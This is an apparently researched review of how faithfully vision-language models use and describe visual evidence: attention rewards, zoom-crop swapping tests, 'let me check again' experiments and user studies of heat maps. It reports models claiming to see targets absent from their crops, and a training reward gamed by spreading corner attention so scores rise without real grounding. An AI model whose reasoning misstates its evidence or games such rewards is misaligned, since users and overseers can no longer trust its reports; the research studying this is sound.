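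Hundal and colleagues also applied CAMAL to agents learning four tasks in the video game Doom. The maps matched the relevant targets better, but the agents' scores did not improve significantly.

### Attention at the edge of the image

Explanation supervision for VLMs often targets attention weights, although a region with a high weight can contribute little to the output. Berger, Chechik and Dalal measured where these weights fall in four VLMs, using 1,800 image-question pairs (*Look Where You Say You're Looking*, October 2026). They divided each region's share of the attention by its share of the image's patches, so a ratio of 1 means no preference for that region.

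| | Border patches | All other patches | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64 (corner) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29 (corner) |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79 (corner) |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86 (corner) |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87 (not on the border) |

The peaks in the corners look like attention sinks, so they don't imply that the models rely on the corners.

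The Self-Saliency training method takes its target regions from the model's own reasoning. A classifier picks out the sentences that describe the image, such as "there is a red car on the left", and a separate detector draws boxes around the objects they mention. The score for a sentence is the average attention inside the boxes divided by the highest attention on any patch. The researchers computed it from the two attention heads whose scores best predicted correct answers. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 8,000 questions, using reinforcement learning that rewards high scores, correct answers and the right format. People don't have to mark regions for the reward, but the detector has to find the right objects.

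The model trained with the attention reward averaged 64.3 across 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 after the same training without the reward and 61.1 for the original model. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. On V\*, accuracy was 82.7% with the reward and 79.6% without it, but the original model reached 84.3%. The published error estimates account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, so the reward's average gain of 0.8 points is modest evidence for the method.

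Berger and colleagues checked whether training had shifted the model's attention towards the objects it mentioned or changed its text to match where it already attended. The trained model wrote about 150 tokens per answer instead of 230 and mentioned larger regions. When the researchers gave the same text to the models from before and after training, the share of attention on the mentioned regions in the two rewarded heads was 0.462 for both models. Across all heads in that layer, the share rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. The model had mostly learned to write descriptions that fitted its existing attention.

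The score can also rise without any added attention to the mentioned region. If the region's average attention is 0.02 and the highest value, in a corner patch, is 0.10, the score is 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. Spreading the corner's attention along the border until the highest value is 0.05 doubles the score. After training, attention in the two heads had moved mainly from the corners to the rest of the border. Dividing by the average attention instead of the maximum prevented this, and the model trained with that version of the reward had a benchmark average of 63.2, no better than training without an attention reward.

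The source of the boxes seemed to matter. Rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre gave an average of 63.4, and rewarding attention to objects named in the question gave 63.3. But none of these comparisons involved changing the image, so they don't show whether the model relies on the objects it mentions.

### When the marks are wrong

Even if supervision changes what a model relies on, the marks may leave out useful evidence. If an annotator marks only the edge of a collapsed lung, training would discourage the model from using a displaced heart, which can be a sign of a severe collapse. Rao and colleagues generally found a trade-off between attribution inside the boxes and accuracy, and note that guidance discourages models from using context. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work by Viviano and colleagues in which supervising maps could help when the test images differed from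 the training images but hurt when they did not. Worse performance does not necessarily mean that the marks left out useful evidence, because a model that stops using a shortcut also does worse on images where the shortcut works.

One way to allow for imprecise annotations is to keep the supervision weak. Ross and colleagues penalized the use of marked pixels instead of deleting them, so a model can still use a marked region if doing so reduces its classification error enough. Annotators can also mark only what is clearly irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and leave doubtful areas unmarked. Using generous boxes with the Energy loss also keeps the supervision weak. But a generous box around the lungs also includes the chest drain, and a mask can't specify which properties of a region the model should use.

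Researchers also disagree about how much of an object a model should use. Hundal and colleagues side with those who want it to consider the whole object, since relying on a few distinctive parts can make it fragile. Others think it can rely on a part that is enough to identify the object. If two similar dog breeds differ only in their ears, an outline of the whole dog doesn't show where they differ.

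Berger and colleagues avoid prescribing regions because a model may have several valid ways to reach an answer. But their reward only measures whether the model's attention matches its text, not whether the evidence is appropriate. A model that wrote "there is a chest drain" and attended to the drain would score highly, even if it used the drain to diagnose a collapsed lung.

When nobody knows which evidence a model should use, Ross and colleagues suggest training several models one after another. Each new model is penalized for large gradients on the pixels where earlier models had them, which pushes it to find another way to solve the task. An expert then chooses among the models. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy without any annotation, but by the last round the networks had partly returned to the squares. To tell which models had stopped relying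 on drains in chest X-rays, the expert would need some images with a drain but no collapsed lung and others with a collapsed lung but no drain.

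## Do vision-language models use the regions they zoom into?

Some recent vision-language models can choose regions of an image to enlarge while answering a question, then continue reasoning with the enlarged crops. Researchers call this "thinking with images", and OpenAI popularised it in 2025 with its o3 model. The crops appear in the transcript, where a reader can easily take them for a record of the evidence behind the answer.

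### A crop adds to what the model receives

A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The model receives an image and a question and writes some reasoning.
2. It requests a crop by giving the coordinates of a box.
3. A program cuts out the box, enlarges it and returns it as another image.
4. The model writes more reasoning, then either requests another crop or answers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, write the result as

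$$\tau = (z_1, v_1, \dots, z_K, v_K, z_{K+1}, \hat{y}) ,$$

where each $z$ is a piece of reasoning, each $v$ is a crop and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. At every step the model also has the question and the full image. With early masking, the predictor receives only the selected region. Here the crop comes on top of everything else, so nothing in the architecture forces the answer to depend on it.

When asked for the colour of a small cart in a photograph, a model might get the colour from the zoomed-in crop, or it might get it from the full image even though it also zooms in.

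| Cart in the full image | Cart in the crop | Model that reads the crop | Model that reads the full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Green | Red | Red | Green |
| Red | Green | Green | Red |
| Red | Red | Red | Red |

In ordinary use, the crop always matches the full image, so the two models produce the same transcripts. The second model relies on the cart, and its crop marks the right region, but it would give the same answer if the crop showed a brick wall. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change either the crop or the full image and leave the other alone.

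Zooming can still be useful, even though it adds no information about the scene. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on counting objects in strips of 6 to 20, spread across ten token positions. A simple classifier trained on the image tokens recovered the correct count for every test strip. The model counted at least 93.3% of the strips correctly when they had six or eight objects, 26.7% when they had ten, and none when they had more. The tokens therefore contained the count even when the language model couldn't extract it. Enlarging part of an image spreads its content over more tokens, which can make such information usable.

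### Swapping the crop

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models' statements about a crop depend on what it shows. They ran three models on V\*, the benchmark of questions about small details, and stopped each one at its first request for a crop. They returned either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it, and a language model judged whether the next piece of reasoning described the target as visible. On replaced crops, the language model's judgments matched those of human annotators in 95.6% of cases. The last row of the table is for Zhao and colleagues' own model.

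| Model | Denies a visible target | Claims to see an absent target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported the target as visible about equally often whether or not it was in the crop, so readers can't use these reports to judge what the crop contains. It did the same for 98.0% of plain black images. PixelReasoner responded somewhat to the content of ordinary crops, but it also reported the target as visible in about 95% of black or grey images.

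CodeV made the opposite error, reporting most plainly visible targets as absent, although its developers had rewarded it for zooming into the correct region. It rarely reported that a target was present, but was nearly always right when it did. Human annotators found that when the crop missed the target, CodeV requested another crop in 76.2% of cases. These requests are little evidence that it had detected a mistake, because it also reported targets as absent when they were in plain view.

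The models also often cropped the wrong region. Annotators found the target in 66.3% of DeepEyes' first crops, 67.5% of CodeV's and 52.4% of PixelReasoner's. When DeepEyes received a crop of the wrong region, it continued as if the target were there in 90.9% of cases.

The researchers call a model faithful if its text is consistent with the crops it receives. By this definition, a model could be faithful because it describes every crop correctly, yet still take its answer from the full image. Checking whether the answer depends on the crop requires a separate test.

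### Does the answer depend on the crop?

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the crops in finished transcripts with pieces from elsewhere in the image and measured how often the final answer was still correct. On V\*, accuracy fell by 1.05 percentage points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for PixelReasoner, and neither change was statistically significant. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning while leaving the crops unchanged lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

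There are several possible reasons the crops had little effect. The model still had the full image, so either the crop or the image may have been enough, just as either of two dogs is enough for the label "dog". In transcripts with several crops, the text after the first crop was also kept, and it may already have stated what that crop showed. Average accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. Still, the result shows that these models seldom needed the right crop to answer correctly.

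Tests without the zoom tool support this. Zhao and colleagues found that zooming improved accuracy by at most 3.0 points on V\* and the 8K version of HR-Bench, a test with very large images. DeepEyes scored slightly lower on V\* with the tool (81.8%) than without it (83.8%). DeepEyes and CodeV requested crops for at least 94% of questions. The paper's main text gives the same figure for PixelReasoner, but its detailed results show 41% to 76%, depending on the benchmark. PixelReasoner's small gains may therefore partly reflect how often it didn't zoom.

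DeepEyes' crops may matter so little because the model usually answers before requesting one. When asked about the colour of a cart, for example, it wrote that the cart was green, chose the option "green", and only then requested a crop. It stated or implied an answer before the first crop for 88.0% of questions, and its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases, or 83.7% of all cases. This agreement alone doesn't prove that the crop was irrelevant, since a conflicting crop might have changed the answer. But such a change is unlikely, because DeepEyes reports that the target is visible even in a black image.

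The other two models need a different explanation. PixelReasoner inferred an answer before the crop for only 21.8% of questions and CodeV for 8.2%.

### How training can make zooming decorative

Zhao and colleagues suspect that models ignore the crops because of the questions they are trained on. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time whether or not it uses the crop, using the crop earns no extra reward, so training doesn't favour it. Training does favour using the crop when it raises accuracy, for example from 25% with the full image alone to 90%.

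Training can also move questions from the second group to the first. The researchers repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy on V\* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of claiming to see absent targets rose from 51.7% to 100%. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that one change caused the other.

Their remedy is to train on questions for which the crop still helps. A question $q$ about image $I$ qualifies if

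$$\mathrm{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \mathrm{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta ,$$

where $V^+$ is the correct crop, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct, and $\delta$ is a minimum improvement. The researchers recalculate both accuracies with the current model throughout training, because a question that needs zooming at first may not need it later. They generated questions about objects no more than 64 pixels wide or high in much larger images. Even so, only 22.6% of the questions they checked qualified.

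The comparison works only if the model's accuracy without zooming reflects what it can do from the full image. A model that always zooms gets little training in answering directly, so it may appear to need the crop when it doesn't. Training therefore gives a bonus for correct answers without zooming on questions the model already answers fairly reliably that way. Some training images also have the evidence hidden, and the correct response is that the question can't be answered. Others have similar edits in irrelevant places, so that the model doesn't learn to treat any edit as a sign that the question is unanswerable.

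The resulting model, FaithTwI, correctly recognised whether the crop contained the target in 94.5% of cases. Its accuracy on V\* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the 8K images of HR-Bench, it scored 77.3% with zooming and 71.5% without, so zooming now added 5.8 points.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had also trained the model on 1,000 worked examples. In the examples with zooming, each crop comes with text that describes it and states whether the target is visible, followed by either an answer or a zoom into another region. They trained versions that lacked one or more of these components.

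| Version | Claims to see an absent target | Correct recognition | V\* accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Without question selection or the bonus | 7.4% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Without the worked examples | 96.3% | 51.9% | 88.0% |

The worked examples account for most of the improvement in recognition. With better questions but no examples, the model still reported almost every absent target as present, which suggests that unsuitable questions were not the only cause of the false claims. Selecting questions seems to matter more for difficult images. Removing both the selection and the bonus lowered accuracy on the 8K images from 77.3% to 71.9%.

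The audit covered only small, open models with about 7 billion parameters. It did not include o3 or any other large commercial system, so the percentages can't be carried over to those systems. The researchers also applied their training method to two models with 4 billion parameters.

### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

Liu and colleagues blame the reward rather than the questions. Earlier training methods rewarded a model for including crops without checking what they showed. Their alternative is

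$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m .$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. The sufficiency term $r_s$ is 1 if a separate, larger model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality term $r_m$ is the average number of crop tokens across several attempts at the same question, divided by the number in the current attempt. If the average is 800 tokens, an attempt with 400 scores 2 and one with 1,600 scores ½. Training multiplies $r_s$ by $r_m$, so a small crop adds to the reward only if it is also sufficient.

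Without the minimality term, the model learned to request very large crops, sometimes the entire image. With both terms, the crops became much more informative. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, could answer 75.9% of V\* questions from these crops alone, compared with 41.0% from PixelReasoner's.

The effect on the final answer was smaller. Misplaced crops reduced the new model's V\* accuracy by a statistically significant 3.66 points, compared with 1.64 for PixelReasoner. But mistakes in the written reasoning also reduced accuracy more, by 17.80 points instead of 8.20, so wrong crops had about a fifth of the effect of wrong text in both models. On HR-Bench, wrong crops had no significant average effect on the new model.

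A sufficient crop shows that the region contains the answer, but not that the model found the answer there, because a different model judges the crop. A model that answered from the full image and then cropped the part that supports its answer would receive the full reward.

### "Let me check the figure again"

Even without a zoom tool, models often write that they are taking another look. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models re-examine the image after writing this. They assembled 800 pairs of similar images, mostly diagrams and charts, where the same question has a different answer for each image. After a model had reasoned about one image, they swapped in the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own text, and let it continue.

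Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest of the 15 open models they tested, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly without the swap and 34.1% with it. Accuracy fell much less, from 81.1% to 61.3%, for the corresponding model without special training for long reasoning. The reasoning model did about as badly (35.3%) when the researchers swapped images, where possible, at a point where it had written a sentence like the added one itself, so the added sentence didn't cause the drop.

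The model could read the new image, since its accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a user asked it to check again in a separate message, with all the earlier reasoning left in place. Shortening that reasoning also helped. In a smaller reasoning model, doubling the attention weights on image tokens after the swap raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, which suggests that too little information from the image was reaching the later text.

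The experiment undermines the assumption that a sentence about checking the image is evidence that the model checked it. This matters most when the first reading was wrong, because a reader may take the sentence as a reason to trust that reading. Continuing from earlier notes is usually harmless, since pictures don't normally change halfway through an answer. The original reasoning may also have been firmly based on the original image.

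*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined written reasoning by asking models to compare 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs. The differences were missing objects and changes in colour or position. When only one small thing differed, GPT-4o gave contradictory answers to "are they the same?" and "are they different?" for 22.8% of the hardest pairs and 5.0% of the easiest.

On image pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V detected that something had changed in 92.5% of them but scored only 58.3% for faithful reasoning. Lv and colleagues describe this as "seeing but lying". But the first score only requires detecting any change, while the second measures how well the whole explanation matches the images. GLM-4.5V also scored only 67.0% for reporting the right number of differences, so some of the gap probably comes from differences it missed.

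One proposed remedy, which needs no training, strengthens attention to the image, weakens the layers that seem to override it, and favours words whose probability drops when the relevant region is masked. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's faithful-reasoning score from 29.5% to 33.7%.

### Blurring the region the question is about

A model can pass over a relevant region whether or not it zooms. To measure how often this happens, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used a detector to find the object a question mentions, blurred it and compared the model's output before and after. The measure is

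$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_w f(w \mid x, q)\, \log \frac{f(w \mid x, q)}{f(w \mid x_\sigma, q)} ,$$

where $f$ is the model's probability for each possible next token $w$, $x$ is the original image and $x_\sigma$ is the blurred one. A value of 0 means that blurring had no effect. Zhang counts values below 0.05 as insensitive. Across six models and three benchmarks, this applied to between 40% and 97% of the questions.

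Some noticeable changes still fall below the threshold. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, the value is only 0.037. Blurring also preserves some of the object's content. When Zhang blurred the whole image, only 6% of 200 questions stayed below the threshold for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 41.5% when he blurred only the marked region. The model was clearly using the image, but it often didn't need the region's sharp details. Harsher changes can have larger effects, as greying out cells did in the *AnswerMap* test.

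Zhang also examined where the information was lost. On 83 questions that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on the six models' image features distinguished blurred images from sharp ones 72% to 79% of the time. Blurring changed the models' most likely first token on only 2% to 11% of these questions. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of more than 0.65 for every model. But random guessing would score 50% on the probe's task, so the subtraction exaggerates the gap. A trace of blur in the features also isn't necessarily a reason for the answer to change.

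An insensitive answer is also not necessarily wrong. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of its answers and none of the most sensitive fifth. But on a benchmark of basic visual properties, it made errors on 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% of the most sensitive fifth.

### When a sharp crop misleads

If a model ignores its crops, one might try to make it depend on them more. But a crop also removes information. Suppose a suspicious line lies at column 800 of an X-ray that is 1,000 pixels wide. A crop that starts at column 700 and enlarges everything four times puts the line at column 400. In general, a point at row $r$ and column $c$ moves to

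$$\big(s\,(r - r_0),\; s\,(c - c_0)\big) ,$$

where $(r_0, c_0)$ is the corner of the crop and $s$ is the enlargement. The crop may show the line clearly without showing which lung it is in. Two X-rays could contain exactly the same crop and require different answers.

*ResVision* gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a crop from each of 50 images and asked it to locate the detail in the complete scene. Accuracy was 72% at every enlargement from 1 to 4 times when the model saw the complete image next to the crop, but only 40% to 58% when it saw an enlarged crop alone. Some loss is unavoidable, since the surroundings contain much of what the task asks for. The difference is large, although the test has only 50 images.

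In ordinary zooming, the full image may be several steps back in the conversation, and the model has to work out how each new crop relates to it. *ResVision* therefore returns the full image again with every crop. It also resizes the image at the start so that finely detailed images get more tokens. *ResVision* tests four open models, most of them far larger than those in the crop-swapping audit, on 29 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 72.05% without zooming, 73.65% with an existing zooming method and 75.93% with both changes. The gain over the existing method combines the effects of repeating the image and resizing it.

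Resending the full image with each new crop makes the model's evidence harder to audit, because the full image also contains the region in the crop. If the model is asked the colour of a cart and answers "green", it could have got the colour from the crop or from either copy of the full image. An auditor would have to recolour the cart in the crop alone to test whether the crop mattered, and in all three images to test whether the cart mattered at all.

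## Do people judge a model better when they see its evidence?

An auditor can recolour a cart in three images to test what a model relies on, but most people who use an image model see only its answer, perhaps with a heat map or a crop, and have to decide how far to trust it. Seeing the evidence could help them predict the model's output for a new image, notice when an answer is wrong, or discover that the model relies on a shortcut.

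An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not the others. If faithful maps show that an X-ray model diagnoses collapsed lungs from chest drains, a user can soon predict its output for other patients with drains. But the maps don't show that the diagnosis is wrong for a patient whose lung has healed but who still has a drain, and the user needs medical knowledge from elsewhere to recognise the drain as a shortcut.

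### Predicting the output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well 1,150 online participants could predict a model's outputs. Each person studied 15 images with the model's outputs, in three batches of five. Most groups also saw heat maps from one of six methods. After each batch, participants predicted the outputs for seven new images, shown without maps so that a map couldn't give the answer away. A control group studied maps that showed visually conspicuous areas and were computed without using the model.

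The researchers ran the experiment on three classifiers, with about 240 people in each analysis. The first had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, the second separated the leaves of two plant families, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of classifier outputs that participants predicted correctly after the last batch.

| | No map | Control map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
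|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Across all three batches, three of the six methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. The type of map accounted for 8.9% of the variation between participants' scores on huskies and 4.2% on leaves.

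The husky result is encouraging for shortcut detection, since people who can predict the model's output from the snow have probably noticed that the model uses it. But the study didn't measure whether they considered this a fault. Snow is also easy to see and name, unlike the blurred backgrounds in the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, who found explanations largely ineffective for detecting them.

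Maps that were more faithful by the deletion test were not more useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the areas they highlighted looked more alike between the two classes. This fits the explanation, although three tasks are few to test it on.

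### Noticing a wrong answer

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether visual evidence helps people detect a model's errors. They showed 320 lay users photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small area that gives the label high confidence. A fourth saw a map of conspicuous objects, made without using the classifier. A fifth saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class.

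| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped people judge the classifier's labels significantly better than Grad-CAM did, even though they don't show which region the classifier relied on. For example, when the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the photographs showed plumage that the bird in the picture lacked. A heat map often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. On dog breeds, which few lay users know well, people judged significantly worse with the similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with the classifier's confidence alone.

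The network had mislabeled two thirds of the test images, half of those because of tiny alterations designed to fool it. The researchers therefore also estimated accuracy for an ordinary mix of unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, accepting only labels above a fixed confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and the best heat-map group reached 88.8%. All three heat-map groups beat the fixed rule by about 6 to 8 points, including the group whose maps ignored the classifier, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing what the classifier relied on.

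*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) extended such tests to models with built-in explanations. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and tried to choose the correct label, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The researchers hid the label names so that participants had to use the explanations. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

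| | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the right label of four, model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Participants believed most of the wrong predictions, but no group judged these predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much of that belief the explanations caused.

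In the four-label task, when the model was wrong, participants with Grad-CAM maps chose the correct label only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. When asked which label the model had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore helped people recognise the model's answer much more than they helped them judge whether it was correct.

Each of BagNet's heat maps adds up exactly to the score for one class, so the model's answer is the class whose map has the largest total. Participants identified that answer in 50.4% of cases when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes probably looked much the same to them. An exact account of a model's calculation can therefore still be hard for people to read.

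The prototype results are harder to interpret. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), but participants saw simplified versions of both prototype models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity values and separated the prototypes by class, although many of these models reach decisions differently.

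Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and found benefits, null effects and sometimes harm. Maps helped more often with tasks about the model, such as predicting its output, than with tasks about the image, such as naming what it showed. In tasks about the image, they usually helped only when the model was right. The choice of mapping method made surprisingly little difference. Müller did not exclude studies for small samples or weak statistics, so the review is better evidence of how much results vary than of any average effect.

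### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether experts recognise a shortcut. In this randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

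Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
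| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. This doesn't prove that explanations have no effect, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians without AI.

The problem was visible in the maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its explanations pointed to low bone density. Another was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its explanation highlighted body fat. In one case where the map clearly marked areas outside the lungs,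 some clinicians still diagnosed a pneumonia that the patient didn't have.

A viewer can't tell from a highlighted bone that the model is using age. Clinicians also saw only three biased predictions, whereas the people who learned to predict the husky classifier could compare 15 images. Shortcuts may be easier to recognise across many cases than in one patient, as with the fingers in BagNet's highest-scoring patches for "tench". The clinicians were asked to diagnose each patient, not to look for a pattern in the model's mistakes.

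More recent medical evidence is still limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad maps as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not significant. Practice could have contributed to both increases, so the maps themselves may have added less than 0.8 percentage points.

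### A wrong diagnosis with a map in the right place

An attentive clinician has reason to be suspicious when a map highlights the bones, but Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) found in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a map can also highlight diseased tissue when the diagnosis is wrong. They computed 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for three networks and compared them with boxes around 14 kinds of finding, keeping only boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on.

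Even for correct predictions, only a modest amount of attribution fell inside the boxes, with a score of at most 0.153 for any network. But when a network predicted the wrong finding on an abnormal X-ray, its map still concentrated on the abnormal regions more than expected at the researchers' chance level (a pooled difference of 9.8%). A Swin transformer's maps also highlighted the area of 51.4% of the findings it missed.

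Suppose a model reports a tumour in a patient who has pneumonia, and the map highlights the infected tissue. The doctor looks there, sees an abnormality and may take it as confirmation of the diagnosis. But the map only helps the doctor find the abnormality, not check whether it is a tumour.

A well-placed map should add less confidence the more often such maps also accompany mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 reports are correct, and the map covers a real abnormality in 80% of the correct reports and 70% of the wrong ones. Then 64 correct reports and 14 wrong ones have well-placed maps, so a report with such a map has a 64/78, or 82%, chance of being correct. The map should raise the doctor's confidence by only two percentage points.

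Zain and colleagues audited maps and did not test whether doctors trusted them. They used one dataset and only the maps for each network's top prediction, which excluded collapsed lungs. For one of the three networks, the maps produced after the researchers randomised its weights still had a correlation of 0.512 with the originals. Some of the well-placed maps may therefore reflect the X-ray's appearance more than what the network had learned.

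### Can people tell what a feature stands for?

If a map's main weakness is that it shows only where the evidence is, one remedy is to show which internal features the model used. This helps only if people can tell what those features represent. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do this for two transformers trained with labels and four foundation models (large models pretrained for many uses).

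The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features and selected those that contributed most to an ImageNet classifier built on each model. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that strongly activated it, nine photographs in which it had high values, and RISE maps showing where it occurred in those photographs. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. Others described it in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

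A click scored 50 if the map's value there was average for the image and 100 if it was the highest. One score for the descriptions measured how well the text matched the feature's image patches according to CLIP, with chance at 0.19. Another measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Click score | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
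| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, smaller, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP (similar to CLIP) | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

On the first three measures, all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. The order of the models stayed broadly the same when the researchers scored the clicks with another mapping method, and the match scores remained consistent when they replaced CLIP with six alternatives.

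Features confined to small areas were easier to understand. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. The researchers also conclude that readability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish that. All the correlations between readability and classification or segmentation accuracy were negative, and even one of −0.77 was not statistically significant, so a trade-off between performance and readability remains possible.

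DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings and the lowest scores for clicks and agreement, so people can feel that they understand a feature when they don't. This is a problem for trials that measure only opinions, such as the one in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), in which 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Those ratings don't measure whether the students would have noticed a wrong answer.

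### Displays that people can check or change

Some evidence is easy for a person to verify. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested CoExVQA, a model that answers questions about documents and displays the region containing its answer. Participants could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones by looking at the displayed region, and they often recovered the right answer from that region alone. Someone who can read the relevant line of a form can check the answer directly, whereas someone shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to make a diagnosis. The paper also claims that the display doesn't cause blind trust, but it bases this on participants saying they would double-check answers. The clinicians' diagnoses are stronger evidence about blind trust because they record what people did.

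Another option is to let users change the evidence and run the model again. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this with 18 machine-learning experts and a bird classifier in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. The classifier finds 50 similar training photographs, compares them with the new photograph patch by patch, and chooses a species. In the interactive version, users could select which patches of a 7 by 7 grid it should compare, then see the classifier's new answer. Users had to decide whether the original answer was correct, and it was correct for half of the photographs.

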